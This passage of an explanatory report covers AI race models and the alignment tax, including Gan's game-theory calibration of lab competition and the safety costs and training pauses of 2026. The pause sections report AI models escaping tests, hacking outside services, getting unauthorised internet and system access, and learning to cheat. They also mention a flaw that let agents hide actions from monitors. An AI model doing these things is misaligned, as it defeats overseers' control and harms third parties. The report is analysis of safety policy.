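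If the full-speed risk is 25%, a hurdle of only 1.7% a month produces the same 50% share, and the year's lead has to multiply the odds by 1.12. The common rule lowers the risk from 25% to 3.8%, with a research share of 0.72% and a takeoff of about 48 months. Removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if it is done first and 20% if it is done second. The average is 44%, so the harm that laboratories ignore now explains more of the gap than the contest does.

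That refitting reduces both the danger and the intensity of the contest. If the risk fell to 25% but a year's lead were still worth odds of 2.5 to one, the value of a month would never reach the hurdle, and the laboratories would race faster, putting everything they could into research.

The calibration fails when the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%. No strength of contest then makes 50% research an equilibrium, because discounting and the ignored harm alone push laboratories past 50%. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, though an estimate that assumes a full-speed takeoff should be higher than one that doesn't.

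The fit also fails if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. This is a serious limitation because the median forecasts Gan cites of its length run from 9 to 18 months. In a short takeoff, each month of delay adds so much exposure to dangerous systems that slowing down a little is hardly worth it. A laboratory whose rivals choose 50% would do better either to slow almost to a halt or to go as fast as possible. If the takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months and κ keeps its original value, the laboratories race at the limit of 95% research. Longer takeoffs cause less trouble. Doubling the period to 36 months and refitting leaves the racing risk at 75% and gives a common-rule risk of about 4%.

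### Adding laboratories and restraining one

Each new laboratory is another rival to take the prize from. It also reduces the share of the hazard that any one laboratory counts:

| Laboratories | Hurdle per month | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

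A fifth laboratory has no further effect, because 5% of compute goes to safety and research can't take more than the remaining 95%. Doubling decisiveness (κ) has the same effect as adding a fourth laboratory. Three laboratories then also put 95% of their compute into research, and the risk is 81%. Halving κ instead gives a risk of 49%.

These figures are based on the assumption that the number of laboratories does not change the industry's total hazard at a given research share. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, the hurdle is highest with three laboratories and falls to about 7.5% with five, the same as with two. Each laboratory may then do less research, but the total risk still rises as the number of laboratories grows from one to five.

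The two papers therefore describe different policies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes the race more dangerous. Such a split is closer to breaking up a company. In Gan's model, each added firm brings its own computing power, as a new entrant with fresh investment would.

The two models also differ on how rivals respond when one firm slows down. According to UChicago Harris, competitors should slow down too if the commitment is credible. In Gan's model, their response depends on how large the prize is relative to the stake. When one laboratory slows down, each rival has a better chance of winning and so more to lose in a catastrophe, but it may also gain more from a little extra speed. For small changes in speed, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the stake, where N is the number of laboratories.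 Rivals always slow down when there are two laboratories, but the prize must be more than 3 times the stake when there are three and more than 8 times when there are four, so restraint is less likely to spread when more laboratories compete.

The baseline prize is exactly 3 times the stake, so a slight slowdown by one of the three laboratories has no first-order effect on the others. But if one cuts its research drastically, to the common-rule share of 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35% and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. The cut also leaves the restrained laboratory about four years behind, with roughly a 1% chance of winning the prize. A milder cut to 10% lowers the risk to 68%, compared with 52% if all three made it. Companies that pause alone can expect limited results,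 at least if they affect only their rivals' incentives and no regulator or competitor follows their example.

### Publishing everything

Open publication removes the incentive to race without limiting anyone's research. If every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, all of them work from the same frontier, so extra research brings everyone's arrival forward equally and nobody gains a lead. When one of three laboratories does more research, it advances the shared frontier and raises the shared hazard by a third as much as if all three had done so. It therefore weighs the industry's whole hazard against its own discounting, and the hurdle falls to 0.25% a month, as under the common rule.

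Armstrong and colleagues warned about a different kind of openness, in which teams learn how capable their rivals are but can't use their rivals' work.

Gan presents the result as an ideal case. A laboratory that delays publication keeps a lead until it publishes, and one that holds back its best findings has a private reason to speed up again. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who could also use the published work. It also leaves out people who would use the work to cause harm, since the only danger it includes is a failure or loss of control during development. Even if the incentives work as described, publishing everything could replace one risk with another.

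### The White House Accord

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the President and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, and does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

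In the model, such an agreement leaves the hurdle at 8.3%, so the laboratories race as before. It can still lower the risk if the audits lead laboratories to put more effort into safety. Gan tests this by requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%. If research stayed at 50% of compute, the risk would fall from 75% to about 46%. But the laboratories respond by raising research to 75%, taking the extra compute from their customers, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. Under a common rule on research, the same safety share gives a risk of 4.1%. If audits instead make safety research more productive, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain.

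A fall from 75% to 53.6% is still a larger improvement than one laboratory achieves by stopping almost all its capability research. But it comes from a binding requirement on everyone, and the accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety research.

The conclusion that the accord will not slow the race follows from the assumption that it leaves each company free to choose its speed. In practice, an auditor's findings might persuade a company to postpone a system, and if all the signatories did this, the delays would work like a weak common rule. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits, so a company that postponed a system might not know whether its rivals had done the same. The accord allows the four layers of control to be made law later. Gan points out that this would make the checks binding but still let each company choose its speed.

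## Costs and delays that AI developers accepted in 2025 and 2026

In Gan's model, none of three racing laboratories would accept a month's delay on its own, although a month's delay by all three would make each safer. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed parts of their work without any law requiring it. Researchers and companies also published figures for two other forms of the alignment tax: the performance a model loses in safety training and the computing power that safeguards use. These figures give some idea of how large real taxes might be, although none of them is τ as the race models define it.

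### Reasoning ability lost in safety training

In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues took several reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and trained them further on examples of safe behaviour. They then measured how harmful the models' answers were and how well the models did on three reasoning benchmarks. One set of examples, SafeChain, shows the model how to reason towards a safe answer, while the other, DirectRefusal, teaches it simply to refuse. Both sets made the models safer but worse at reasoning. DirectRefusal reduced harmful behaviour more than SafeChain did, but it also reduced accuracy more.

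This trade-off has the same direction as the score c − s in the 2013 model. But the model's threshold depends on whether the last precautions cost more than the first ones, and two sets of examples are too few to show whether they do.

Later researchers have tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several attempts, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), such methods help but still leave a slight loss.

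*SAVeR²* (2026) proposes a training method meant to avoid the alignment tax, which it defines as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training. The tax counts as zero if performance stays the same or rises, so this measure would miss the gains that supporters of a negative alignment tax expect.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra as much more capable at cyberattacks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better aligned. In a test that tempted the models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them 56% of the time and Astra never did. This shows that capability and safety can rise together from one model to the next, but not how large the alignment tax was. Measuring the tax would require comparing Astra with a version that had gone through the same training without the alignment work.

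The academic measurements have a different weakness in that they may not apply to how companies train their models. Huang and colleagues found a trade-off when they added safety training at the end, after the model had learned to reason. OpenAI now applies its alignment techniques at more stages of training, which could make the trade-off smaller or larger.

### Computing power for safeguards

Companies use classifiers, which are models that recognise dangerous material, to screen users' requests and their models' answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic estimated the cost of its first Constitutional Classifiers by sampling 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai and counting how much text each classifier would have to read and write. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, lists the result alongside Anthropic's figures for a later version. OpenAI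 published a figure for monitoring its own research in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

| Safeguard | Extra computing power | Extra refusals | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifiers on Claude | 23.7% of inference | 0.38 percentage points of traffic | Anthropic |
| Later classifiers on Claude | About 1% | 0.05% of harmless queries | Anthropic |
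| Monitoring of OpenAI's training and evaluations | About 20% of the inference monitored | Not applicable | OpenAI |

(Inference is the running of a model, as opposed to its training.)

With a fixed supply of chips, a company with an overhead of 23.7% can serve about 19% fewer answers. That overhead is more than twice the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Anthropic still deployed classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and by 2026 it had cut the overhead to about 1%, the figure Alexander estimated for testing rules. At least one part of the tax can therefore shrink quickly when a company has a reason to reduce it.

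OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide what its slower safety model should examine, and sometimes runs that model in parallel with the answer so that users don't have to wait. According to *Exstill*, nearly every choice that saves time or computing power in such systems makes something else worse.

The 20% cost of OpenAI's monitoring is different because customers never see it. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces, and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which the company's most capable models use tools. It diverts computing power from performance to safety, as in Jensen and colleagues' model, and a rival that skipped it could do more research with the same chips. OpenAI says the cost varies a lot between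 workloads.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and of four other services (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. It also had early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify either.

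On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI describes how it moved training and evaluation into offline environments and had its strongest models try to escape. The models found several ways out, which the company says it closed.

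Outside checks of OpenAI's safeguards are less complete. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

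OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks in the summer while it strengthened protections against misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. This delay can't simply be added to the two-week pause in some of Astra's training. A company that postpones a release loses sales in the meantime, but it can still use what it learned from building the model.

### Anthropic's pauses and its policy on pausing

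On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reports that it then paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August.

The same post describes earlier measures that slowed Anthropic's work. In February, the company discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to cheat. In April, it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system that checks them, and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped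 work on most new features. These measures can't simply be added up into a total delay, because training could continue during the freeze on changes.

In February, Anthropic had also weakened its promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities, had committed it to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. Version 3.0 withdrew this commitment, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version also includes a public roadmap of safety goals, which are not hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

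The revised policy resembles the 2013 model with public capabilities, in which a leader can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is. Anthropic has sometimes behaved this way. It held Mythos back from February to June 2026, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as later writing that it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Under the new policy, a company with no lead would have no duty to stop.

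### Calls for pacing, and what followed

In his September essay, Amodei asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported the direction, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article.

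Others doubted that much would change. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the agreement rare but pointed to other forces still pushing for acceleration. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested a commercial motive, since spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. If that is right, slowing down saves these companies some money, and their alignment tax is lower than the length of a delay suggests.

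The companies signed the White House Accord at the end of September, but eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed a longer delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve its alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

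By Gan's figures, a laboratory tied with two rivals would lose about 4% of its expected payoff if it alone delayed for six weeks. Anthropic may have had less to lose, because a competitor that stole its weights would wipe out any lead Anthropic had, and a delay that makes theft harder partly protects the company's position in the race. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and made up for some of the lost time.

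The delay is also hard to check from outside. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, which is some independent evidence that it moved the date, since a false statement there carries legal risk. But pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on rivals seeing each other slow down, and they can learn little from a prospectus about when training starts again.

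Investors did not seem to regard the delay as expensive, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. The rise is only weak evidence of that, because index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

There is little sign that one company's pause led another to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its pause in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down. Anthropic disclosed its own pause at the end of the month, but each company was responding to its own incidents. During OpenAI's second pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals. Release dates are weak evidence, since companies finish training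 a model some time before they sell it, so a slowdown in November might not show until the following year.

On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may surpass humans. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before each new step. Amodei asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work. Both proposals would also bind rivals, unlike the companies' own pauses. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that smaller firms can't.

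### Two weeks against seven

Whether a delay of a few weeks is a large tax depends on how long a lead usually lasts. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks.

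As an illustration, suppose that full safety required only OpenAI's two-week pause and that competitors' capabilities span seven weeks. Then τ is 2/7, or about 0.29. With enmity (e) at 1, the 2013 threshold of 1/(en) is 0.33 for three competitors (n = 3) and 0.25 for four. Three competitors would therefore take full precautions, while four would cut corners, with a 12.5% chance of disaster.

The result changes completely with the choice of yardstick. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, and that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The next table gives τ for each of three delays, followed in brackets by the largest number of competitors that would stay fully safe at enmity 1:

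| Delay | Measured against seven weeks | Against four months | Against seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.22 (4) | 0.09 (11) | 0.05 (19) |
| Two weeks | 0.29 (3) | 0.12 (8) | 0.07 (15) |
| Six weeks | 0.86 (none) | 0.35 (2) | 0.20 (5) |

None of these is an estimate of the real τ. The 2013 model requires the spread of capabilities among all competitors, while the time an AI model spends at the top measures only how soon a better one appears, which may come from the same company. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro exactly seven weeks apart, and the second scored about three points higher. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 161.0, but their error ranges overlap almost entirely, so it isn't possible to tell from the index which was ahead.

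The threshold also assumes that no company knows anyone's capability, but these companies can look up one another's scores. When capabilities are public, the 2013 formula has no safe range, and three bitter rivals with a τ of 0.29 face a 35% chance of disaster instead of zero.

The other part of the ratio is just as doubtful, because a pause does not achieve full safety. OpenAI used its two-week pause to improve isolation and monitoring, but about a month after it announced these improvements, another of its models reached the internet. If the pause achieved half of what full safety requires, and the remaining half took another two weeks, τ would be 0.57, more than even two bitter rivals would tolerate. But the pause stopped only part of OpenAI's training, so it probably delayed the company by less than two weeks.

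Some people think full safety would take far longer than any of these pauses. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement. If "many years" means three and the lead is seven months, τ is about 5. In the 2013 model, two rivals at full enmity would then have a 90% chance of disaster.
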